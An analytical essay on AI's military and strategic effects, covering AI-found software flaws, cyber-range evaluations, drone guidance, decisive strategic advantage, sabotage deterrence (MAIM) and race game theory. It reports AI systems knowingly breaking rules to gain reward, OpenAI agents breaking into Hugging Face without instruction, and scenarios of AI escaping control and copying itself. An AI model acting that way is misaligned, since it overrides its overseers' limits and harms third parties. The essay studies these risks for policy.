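The best evidence that AI gives a military and intelligence advantage comes from hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Human reviewers had missed a few of them for decades. Anthropic initially gave the model to about 50 organisations for defensive work, and in October it opened its strongest cyber tools to security professionals who pass its checks. A Chinese analyst quoted in Anthropic's policy paper complained that China was "still sharpening our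 swords" while the other side had a machine gun.

Outside tests support Anthropic's claims about Mythos. The British institute AISI builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks for a model to attack. Its first well-known range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos became the first model to complete it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

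Cyber operations also avoid much of what slows down other military technology. The American and Chinese governments already employ people to break into networks, so a model that finds flaws fits into an existing job. These operators don't need to manufacture anything, and they can often tell quickly whether an attack has worked.

Intelligence work could change almost as fast, because so much of it is reading, translating and comparing documents. Generous and colleagues also point to scientific problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding a way to break a code. They estimate that a team of six specialists might spend a million dollars on one promising idea, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas for a few hundred dollars.

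AI is less promising for planning and political analysis because there is no quick way to test a model's judgment on questions such as what Xi Jinping intends to do about Taiwan. An analyst who trusts a fluent but wrong answer may do worse than one without a model.

### Why it could be slow

*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) examines how electricity changed armed forces between the mid-1800s and the First World War. Electricity gave them searchlights, telephones, radio and better control of naval guns, but not the electric rays that people at the time expected to blow up enemy ammunition stores. Most of these advances took decades to spread. The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship.

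Armed forces also depended on civilian industry for skilled people. Shortly before the First World War, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, when civilians with similar skills could make about $100. Britain had a large electrical industry to draw on, but Russia didn't. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read many of its radio messages. Germany took around 100,000 Russian prisoners in the battle.

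Russia was poorer than Britain in many ways, so Ding and Dafoe also compared the two countries' submarines, which needed a small group of specialists, not a whole industry. Russia kept up fairly well. In the Baltic, British submarines sank 15 merchant ships and Russia's Bars class sank eight. Ding and Dafoe conclude that a technology as general as electricity favours armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. For AI, a strong industry would mean a large pool of ordinary engineers, as in Ding's account of economic growth.

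They suggest that if AI follows electricity's timetable, its military effects could take until around the 2050s to develop fully. This is the weakest part of their argument, because an army that wanted electricity had to buy generators and lay cables, but it can run AI on computers it already has or can buy ready-made. Their history also includes some quick successes in communications and intelligence, where optimists about AI also expect early gains. Russia jammed Japanese naval radio in 1904, and British codebreakers read German diplomatic telegrams during the First World War.

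In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation must change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. Aircraft carriers required a lot of money and organisational change. Britain pioneered them, but the United States and Japan built fleets around them, and few other navies could follow. Suicide bombing cost almost nothing, yet older armed groups such as the Basque separatists ETA didn't adopt it. Horowitz attributes this to their settled ways of operating.

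Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon. He thought commercial AI might spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gaps between them, though the cost of computing could keep the best systems in rich countries. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army could not electrify by buying a single dynamo. They expect the gaps to stay or widen if the strongest armed forces also have the strongest civilian industries. That would disadvantage Russia or Iran, but the effect on China, which has many AI engineers, is less clear.

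Horowitz's theory also implies that the fastest gains may be the hardest to keep. A hacking unit can adopt a new model with little money or reorganisation, but so can a rival's. An air force may need ten years to rebuild its training, supply and command around autonomous aircraft, and a rival that steals the software would still have to make those changes itself.

### Cheap drones and small models

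The largest models may matter less in battle than small ones that do a single job. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy wrongly treats the computing power behind a model as a measure of its danger. Ukraine's armed forces use models with a few million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models. These small models run on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which are roughly one-fourteenth as powerful as the H200 chips that American policymakers debate selling to China.

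These models can improve the exchange ratio, the ratio of what a side destroys to what it spends or loses. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that letting software guide a Ukrainian drone over the last stretch raised its chance of hitting the target from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Jamming is less effective against such a drone because it no longer needs a signal from its pilot. The guidance does not involve a frontier model. If a $500 drone hits 15 per cent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300; guidance that adds $100 and raises the rate to 75 per cent would reduce that to $800. An army that uses hundreds of thousands of drones gains a lot from this.

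Small models can threaten expensive targets too. Gupta and Reddie describe *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to recognise radars and missile launchers on American and allied destroyers. The dataset isn't a working weapon, but chip controls would do little to stop someone from using it to build one.

This is a good argument against judging military strength by frontier models alone, but a weaker one for ignoring them, since a better general model can help engineers write and test the software for a small one. Cheap systems also give their inventor only a short lead. Russia and Ukraine have copied each other's drones throughout the war, and both turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so can't be jammed.

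### What the American and Chinese militaries have bought

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The arrangement with Anthropic broke down within months because the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk while Claude was supporting American operations in Iran, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

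American forces had therefore taken a frontier model from contract to war in less than a year, much faster than electricity's history would suggest. We don't know whether the model made the operations more successful. Iran, which has no comparable model, still hit Amazon's data centres in the Emirates with drones. The dispute also showed that the supplier of a frontier model can object to how the armed forces use it, a weakness that earlier weapons rarely had.

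China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) calls its goal "intelligentization", which means building AI into weapons, command and logistics until it shapes how the whole force fights. Chinese military writers describe it as the stage after mechanisation, which gave armies engines, and informatisation, which gave them networks. Anthropic says that PLA strategists see intelligentization as a way to catch up with the American military and then overtake it, and that the PLA is already buying commercial models. Its examples are DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for cyberattacks.

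Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, but there is independent evidence that the PLA buys from civilian firms. CSET studied nearly 3,000 Chinese military contract notices for AI from 2023 and 2024. State defence companies and institutes won the most contracts, but most organisations with more than one contract were outside that group. Contract notices can't show whether units use what they receive. The PLA hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its ability to use AI in combat is largely unknown, perhaps even to its own commanders.

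Weapons that need new hardware are much slower to change on both sides. Generous and colleagues point out that the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020, isn't due until 2031, and that even modest changes to a nuclear warhead usually take a decade. If AI speeds up science, these weapons may face threats their designers did not imagine.

### What attackers did with AI in 2026

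Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) explains that attackers were combining automated tools built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they were also noisy and therefore easy to detect. The NCSC found no new kinds of weakness being exploited and said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

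The NCSC's November report is evidence against the idea that AI had already transformed cyber conflict by late 2026. It is weaker evidence about what the best-equipped governments can do, because the NCSC could only describe attacks that someone had noticed, and competent spy agencies try hard not to be noticed. A week later, on 1 December, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which describes what the newest models make possible. This is consistent with the November report, which describes what attackers were doing.

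Spies have also used AI, though there is little public evidence of it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. The hackers used an American model, so the American lead in AI gave little protection against them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026, but Booz Allen is a defence contractor that wants the US government to spend more on such tools.

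The NCSC's annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts that AI will make hostile groups faster and more efficient but will not fundamentally change their goals.

### Six months ahead at finding software flaws

Suppose the American government has a model that is six months better at finding software flaws than anything China can use.

A lead in AI matters most against a careful opponent. A hospital with ten-year-old software is vulnerable to anyone with a free AI model, so a better model adds little. But to break into a Chinese military network with every known flaw fixed, an attacker may need a flaw that nobody else has found. China has its own advantage, because its officials can learn of new flaws before the public does. Since 2021 it has required technology suppliers to report new flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours.

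The lead is in finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. It doesn't extend to stolen passwords or missed security updates, which cause many real break-ins. Chinese hackers whom American officials call Volt Typhoon stayed inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, mostly by using known flaws and the networks' own tools.

A six-month lead can separate success from failure, as the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest range suggests. A lead of that size is realistic, since it falls within the British estimate from July of how far open models trail the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes that lag as time for defenders to prepare.

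Secret software flaws used to stay secret for years. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a collection of more than 200 and estimated that outsiders discovered only about 5.7 per cent of them in a year. At that rate, 97 flaws in a stockpile of 100 would still be secret after six months. Suppose that China then gets an equally good model and uses it to find and fix half of the remaining flaws every month. About 12 would be left after nine months and two after a year. The 50 per cent is a guess, but the stockpile would clearly shrink much faster than before.

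Chinese models do catch up with American ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three new cyber ranges, Moonshot's model, downloadable since November, matched the one Anthropic had released in June. But if the United States stays six months ahead, it can keep finding new software flaws as China repairs the old ones, as long as there are still flaws that the newer model can find and the older one can't.

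Software flaws are most obviously useful for spying, and a spy who has broken in can often keep access after the flaw is fixed. The United States could also prepare to disrupt Chinese communications at the start of a war, but as the Viasat attack showed, this gains time that other forces must be ready to use. Some people worry that such attacks could also reach nuclear command systems. The surest benefit of finding flaws is that the government can fix them in its own networks.

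Defenders have already repaired many software flaws. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. But David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on. An attacker whose agent makes a mistake may lose one attempt, while a defender's agent that wrongly shuts down a power station's controls causes the damage it should prevent. Old weapons and industrial machines will probably stay vulnerable longest, since their owners can't easily take them out of service for repairs.

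Defence and attack also conflict, because the United States and China use much of the same software. If Washington reports a flaw in Linux, the fix protects both American and Chinese computers. If it keeps the flaw secret, it gains a way into Chinese networks but leaves American ones open to the same attack, and in about six months China may have a model that can find the flaw too.

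## Decisive strategic advantage

Some people expect a later American lead in AI to force China to give in, and they call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage. A model six months ahead at finding software flaws would help American spies, but it wouldn't give them that much power over China. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), defining it as technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, sums up his question as whether a single AI project will get to "dictate the future". The project would do so by building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task.

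### More than superiority

The term sets a very high bar. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may take much more than the ability to destroy it, because the holder may also need to be safe from future attacks. The bar also depends on the era, since a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

A country with military superiority can expect to win most wars. The United States has had that for decades but still can't disarm Russia. A hegemon sets many of the rules for other states, but they can refuse to follow them and may eventually catch up. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* points out that people who favour racing rarely use Bostrom's term. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, has written of "robust military superiority" for democracies and hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet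 Union collapsed. That sounds like hegemony, although a hegemony nobody could end would come close to what Bostrom meant.

The nearest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, people at the time seriously discussed using it to dominate the world. But the United States had only about nine bombs in 1946 and around fifty in 1948, and the Soviet Union had just survived the loss of much of its territory and industry to Germany. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948 even though he did not have a bomb until 1949.

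Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that an American monopoly on superintelligence would last any longer, because Chinese labs are so close behind. The institute's Sam Roggeveen says that being first to the bomb mattered enormously in a world war already under way, but that it is less clear whether coming second made much difference in the Cold War.

Suppose the first state to reach superintelligence would win everything. Even a government that cares only about its own gains, and not about how they compare with its rivals' (k = 0 in Grieco's formula), would then have to compete to be first, because it could lose its independence if a rival got there before it.

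### The argument and who accepts it

The case for a decisive advantage depends on five premises:

1. AI that improves AI turns a short lead into a large gap in capability.
2. That gap gives the leader usable force or economic dominance.
3. Rivals can't copy, steal, sabotage or deter in time.
4. The leading state keeps control of its own AI.
5. The advantage lasts.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an AI investment fund, made the best-known case for a decisive strategic advantage in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks that "the United States must win", but that China could catch up through theft unless American labs improve their security.

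*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls his view the dominance doctrine and contrasts it with two others. Supporters of the extinction doctrine also expect superintelligence soon but think that people will lose control of it. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the military balance. The paper acknowledges that many experts hedge between these doctrines.

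*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing isn't in anyone's interest, even the likely winner's. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a country that races may lose the race, start a war or lose control of its AI.

### From a short lead to a large gap

Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation could help to build a better one. If this sped up progress enough, the result would be an intelligence explosion. A follower might stay the same number of months behind throughout, but much more would happen in each month. If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader is ahead by a factor of

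2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 | 256 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 | 17 million |

"Capability" has no agreed unit, but here it can mean how much research a country's AI systems get done. If capability doubles every year, today's gap of about three months makes the leader 1.2 times as capable as its rival, which is too little for dominance. If it doubles every month, a six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. Aschenbrenner therefore thinks that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" in a fast intelligence explosion. Bostrom similarly argued that a second project might begin its own takeoff before the first has finished and still be far inferior when the first reaches superintelligence.

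Progress speeds up only if better AI researchers outweigh the growing difficulty of the research. Suppose each doubling of capability doubles the speed of research, but each takes 1.6 times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes 1.6/2, or 0.8, times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months, the second takes 9.6 and the third 7.7. In principle, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years, so some physical limit would have to stop the process.

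If a shortage of chips limits experiments, so that doubling capability makes research only 40 per cent faster, each doubling takes 1.6/1.4, or 1.14, times as long as the last, and progress slows. Anthropic's argument that researchers need chips to find better algorithms is therefore a reason to doubt that software alone could cause an explosion, though it also means that a country with more chips would do better in one.

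Rendall and colleagues write that coding agents are already so crucial to AI engineering that we are arguably seeing the early stages of the process. They cite PostTrainBench, a 2026 test in which AI agents try to turn a raw language model into a useful assistant without human help. The best agents of early 2026 improved the models but generally fell short of the versions made by the companies' researchers. Newer agents are better, but the test covers only one part of AI research.

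In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, most respondents thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite sceptics such as Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, who expect diminishing returns from more computing power and data. If they are right, leading developers would find it harder to advance, while followers could still copy them.

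The public record for 2026 doesn't show the leading labs pulling away from those with fewer chips, as they should be if automated research were already compounding their lead. Companies may, however, have better systems that they haven't released. The evidence that AI speeds up research is much stronger than the evidence that it turns a lead of months into a gap nobody can close.

### Getting past nuclear weapons

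Aschenbrenner's main example of what a technological lead can do is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of soldiers and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI scientists might make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

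But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have second-strike forces, weapons that can survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate, such as missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. To dominate a country with such forces, the leader in AI would have to destroy or disable nearly all of these weapons at once.

Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make this possible. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each missile that was still launched. Others have suggested that AI might help attack the command systems that send launch orders.

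Having many launchers makes it harder for an attacker to destroy them all. If a country has 100 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. This assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently. A single cyberattack that blocked launch orders could disable all 100 together, so command systems are probably a greater weakness than the launchers.

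Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures, such as adding decoys or moving launchers more often, could defeat such attacks, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. His argument is persuasive for a lead of a year or two, since the defender would be improving its own AI too. It is less persuasive for the huge leads in the bottom row of the table, because nobody can say much about what the leader might invent.

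Economic dominance alone wouldn't give a country a decisive strategic advantage. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of per cent a year. After a decade, an economy growing at 30 per cent a year would be ten times as large as one that started at the same size and grew at 3 per cent. But the American economy is already more than ten times as large as Russia's, and Russia can still deter the United States.

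In Grace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong objection to the idea of a small group taking over, but a much weaker one when the leader is a superpower. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would only need to triple its output to match everyone else combined.

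AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never enables anyone to win one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country that merely fears losing its deterrent may put its forces on hair-trigger alert, and that AI may shorten the time leaders have to decide. Autonomous weapons could also do so much damage, without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, that the victim threatens nuclear retaliation.

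### Copying, theft and sabotage

A rival that sees the leader pulling away may not wait. It can keep copying models, as Chinese labs do through distillation, or steal one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe five security levels, the highest of which would stop top-priority operations by well-resourced states. In 2025 they placed AI companies at levels two to three and doubted that a few months of quick fixes could raise them to level four or five.

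Aschenbrenner agrees that security is poor and thinks China could steal an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion. Theft wouldn't make the two sides equal, however, because a country with one seventh of the leader's computing power could run only about a seventh as many copies of the stolen system.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, worked with Alexandr Wang and Eric Schmidt on a 2025 proposal that relies on sabotage. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They accept that superintelligence could give one state dominance, but they think its rivals would disable the project first. States would spy on each other's AI work, and if one seemed close to letting AI do all its AI research, the others would respond in steps. They might start by secretly spoiling a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data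 centres.

MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But a nuclear power deters by threatening to retaliate, while under MAIM a state stops the dangerous project before it succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. The threat can work even if the victim never finds out who was responsible, because the victim only needs to know that its project will probably fail. Hendrycks and Khoja also want agreed inspections and clearer warnings about what would provoke an attack.

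Critics have found several problems with it:

- States may misjudge how close a rival is. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack for no reason. It might also miss a better algorithm, as American officials were surprised by DeepSeek's R1.
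- There may be too little time. David Abecassis thinks that once AI does all the research, superintelligence could follow within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years.
- The punishment may be too mild. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try.
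- Data centres may become harder to sabotage. If developers protect them well against spies and hackers, only missiles will be left, and the target may be in a country with nuclear weapons.

The third objection is the most serious. Suppose a project costs 10 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. A state that cares only about those amounts will try unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival, because protecting the project would slow the work and show other states what the rival intends.

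MAIM would also get harder to sustain. As algorithms and hardware improve, developers will need fewer chips in one place, so there will be less to bomb. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think MAIM could delay superintelligence but not stop it permanently.

A frightened rival could also go to war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed country over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

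All this makes it unlikely that a lead built up over years would go unanswered. Rivals would find it much harder to answer a lead that grew from modest to overwhelming in a few weeks. Their chances therefore depend heavily on how fast AI improves and on whether they notice the lead.

### Who would control the winner's AI

A state cannot use AI to dominate others if the AI stops obeying it. Aschenbrenner takes this danger seriously and uses it as an argument for racing. He writes that a country with a "healthy lead" could use some of it to work on safety, for instance by pausing for six months during the intelligence explosion. More capable AI could also help researchers work out how to control its successors.

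But the faster AI improves, the more of its advantage a leading state loses with each month of caution. If AI capability doubles every month, a state that is six months ahead and spends three of them on safety sees its advantage fall from a factor of 64 to 8. If capability doubles every year, the advantage falls only from 1.4 to 1.2. Leaders would therefore be most reluctant to pause when AI is improving fast enough for a short lead to be decisive.

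Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research tries to find out whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use to a government that isn't willing to stop if it is.

Developers can't yet reliably control even their current AI systems. Rendall and colleagues note that some systems already knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them to get more reward, the score that training teaches them to raise. Their evidence includes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is far from seizing power, but it is a bad sign for plans to hand AI research to far more capable agents.

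Even an obedient AI might obey someone other than the state. Amadori and colleagues describe the danger of a "snap coup", in which an engineer or a small group with secret access uses the system to take over. A country that won the race could lose its constitutional government this way, which could be as bad for its citizens as foreign domination.

### Making it last

Superiority ends when others catch up, unless the leader uses it to stop them. Amadori and colleagues describe how the leader could shut down every other AI programme, by threats or by force, and so make its position permanent. Bostrom calls the result a singleton, a single global authority that nobody can challenge. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with robot police and near-perfect lie detection would face none of the coups or revolts that ended earlier tyrannies.

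The leader would have to be willing to use its advantage this way. The United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly that way, and the monopoly ended. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence with its own goals would be more likely to use such an advantage than a group of people would, partly because people avoid gambles with so much at stake. A democracy that held back on principle might lose its advantage.

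Policing the world would also get harder each year. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in recent language models halved every eight months. If AI systems kept improving at that rate for ten years, the computing power needed would fall by a factor of about 33,000, and a system that once took 100,000 chips would need about three. The trend may not last that long, but a dominant state would need to monitor ever smaller groups of computers, and probably use its own AI to do so. Its ability to do this would depend on the size of its lead, so a permanent advantage requires an even larger lead than a temporary one.

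### What to do at 5, 20 or 60 per cent

Someone who gives each of the five premises a 55 per cent chance, assuming that those before it hold, should give the whole argument about a 5 per cent chance. At 72 per cent each, the figure rises to about 20 per cent, and at 90 per cent each, to about 60 per cent. Giving every premise 90 per cent is hard to justify while AI companies can't reliably keep out foreign spies.

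These figures matter for policy because racing has risks of its own. Suppose that racing raises America's chance of reaching superintelligence before China by 15 percentage points, but adds 3 points to the risk of a catastrophic war or loss of control. Treat the catastrophe and Chinese domination as equally bad:

| Chance that the first to arrive wins everything | Reduction in risk of Chinese domination | Added risk of catastrophe | Net effect of racing on total risk |
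|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.75 points | 3 points | 2.25 points worse |
| 20% | 3 points | 3 points | None |
| 60% | 9 points | 3 points | 6 points better |

The inputs are guesses, and a small change can reverse the answer. If the catastrophe is twice as bad as domination, because it could kill everyone, racing breaks even at 40 per cent instead of 20. The added risk also shouldn't stay at 3 points. Anyone who gives the argument 60 per cent must expect AI to improve very fast, which would leave less time for safety and give China more reason to attack. If the added risk rises to 9 points, the benefit of racing disappears even at 60 per cent.

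Racing can also make a rival race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a game in which each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for both racing to 1, to reflect the dangers of racing and doubts about a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

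On their numbers, however, racing is still never the worse choice. If the rival holds back, racing and holding back both give 3. If the rival races, racing gives 1 and holding back gives 0. Their case therefore depends on how the rival reacts. If China is certain to race when the United States does, holding back is better as long as the chance of China racing even if the United States holds back is below two thirds. In the original game, the limit is one third. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

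If the chance of losing the country's independence is 5 per cent, a government should mostly pursue the ordinary advantages of AI and avoid taking large risks to be first. That chance is still far too high to ignore, and many of the precautions are cheap or useful anyway. Governments can protect model weights from theft, check that nuclear command systems can survive cyberattacks, and require labs to report how much of their research AI is doing.

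At 20 per cent, expensive precautions make sense. A government could pay to bring the leading labs up to the highest security level, spread its nuclear forces more widely, and assign many more analysts to its rivals' automated research. It would aim to stay close enough to the frontier that nobody could suddenly get far ahead of it, a more modest goal than the largest possible lead. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* supports this aim, arguing that even if America reaches superintelligence first, China is unlikely to lose its power as long as its AI stays nearly as good as America's.

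At 60 per cent, a government could hardly leave the most advanced AI to private companies. It would probably take control of the largest projects, guard them like nuclear weapons laboratories, and accept heavy economic losses to keep them ahead or to stop all such projects, including its own. But if Chinese leaders also believed the argument, they would see an American project close to success as a threat to their survival, and would have the same reasons to sabotage it as Washington would have to sabotage a Chinese one.

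## Interests that rivals share

A race to superintelligence could end in a disaster that hurts both the United States and China. Criminals or terrorists could misuse AI models, and AI could help start a war that neither government wants. Both countries have an interest in preventing these outcomes, but neither can prevent any of them alone.

AI agents that escape their developers' control could copy themselves onto computers in any country, so a country that builds its own systems carefully is still exposed to a rival's careless ones. If American and Chinese labs each had an independent 5 per cent risk of such an escape every year, the annual chance of at least one escape would be almost 10 per cent. A country that eliminated its own risk would still face the other's 5 per cent.

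Rivals also share an interest in preventing misuse. A terrorist who wants help making a virus needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, whoever built it. If every American model has strong safeguards but an equally capable open-weight Chinese model doesn't, the American safeguards achieve little. When Moonshot limited Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, it protected Americans as well as Chinese people.

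War could start by accident if a government thought its rival had ordered something an AI did on its own. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. If they had broken into a Chinese ministry instead, officials in Beijing would have had to guess whether the US government had ordered the attack.

Preventing these disasters benefits both countries without putting either ahead, though each would still like the other to exercise most of the restraint.

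### A race with a shared catastrophe

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 10 to a state and losing is worth −10. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so on average these cancel out. A catastrophe costs each side a further 200, whoever caused it, and there is no risk of one if both hold back. Racing alone at a 2 per cent risk is then worth 10 − 0.02 × 200 = 6. The table shows what one state can expect when a joint race is slightly more dangerous than racing alone:

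| Outcome | Risk of 2% alone, 2.4% together | Risk of 10% alone, 12% together |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only this state races | 6 | −10 |
| Both race | −4.8 | −24 |
| Only the rival races | −14 | −30 |

With the lower risks, each state races whatever it expects the other to do, because racing brings 6 rather than 0 if the rival holds back and −4.8 rather than −14 if the rival races. Both end up with −4.8 when they could have had 0, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. With the higher risks, each state does what it expects its rival to do, because racing brings −10 rather than 0 if the rival holds back, but −24 rather than −30 if the rival races. The outcome then depends on whether each state trusts the other to hold back.

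A state can be better off holding back even if it doesn't fully trust its rival to do the same. With risks of 10 and 12 per cent, holding back is the better choice if the rival is more than 37.5 per cent likely to hold back too. With risks of 6 and 7.2 per cent, the threshold is 79 per cent. Governments that think the danger is only moderate therefore need much better evidence that a rival will hold back than governments that think it is high.

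Verification can help even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the two states agree to hold back, and a state that catches the other cheating joins the race at once. A state that cheats gets 6 if it is not caught and −4.8 if it is, so it expects to lose by cheating if the chance of detection is above 56 per cent. This assumes that the cheating state gets no useful head start before its rival finds out, which is doubtful if AI is improving quickly.

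A desire to be ahead has the opposite effect. The catastrophe hurts both sides equally, so a state that races alone still ends up 20 better off than its rival. If its k in Grieco's formula is 0.6, racing alone at a 10 per cent risk is worth −10 + 0.6 × 20 = 2 to it, and it will race even against a rival it trusts completely. The more a government values the lead for its own sake, the higher the risk must be before it stops racing.

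### When stopping is in a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that stopping the pursuit of superintelligence can be in each state's own interest if the danger is great enough. This answers a common objection to a moratorium, that no state would stop while its rival might continue. In the paper's model, two states either race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or pause, with none. The outcome depends on how far one state is ahead, how much the winner gains at the loser's expense, how bad a loss of control would be, and how uncertain everyone is about what it takes to build superintelligence.

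They find four possible "worlds":

- In **Preemption**, both states race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In **Trust**, both would rather pause together than race together, but each is afraid to pause alone.
- In **Safe Harmony**, both pause whatever the other does.
- In **Subversion**, the leader pauses because it is worried about catastrophe and likely to win anyway, while the follower races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

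The first column of the table above is a case of Preemption and the second is one of Trust. Safe Harmony would appear if a joint race were much more dangerous than racing alone. For example, if the risk were 10 per cent when one state races and 16 per cent when both do, a state would get −32 by joining a race and −30 by staying out. Subversion requires unequal states, so it can't arise in a symmetrical game.

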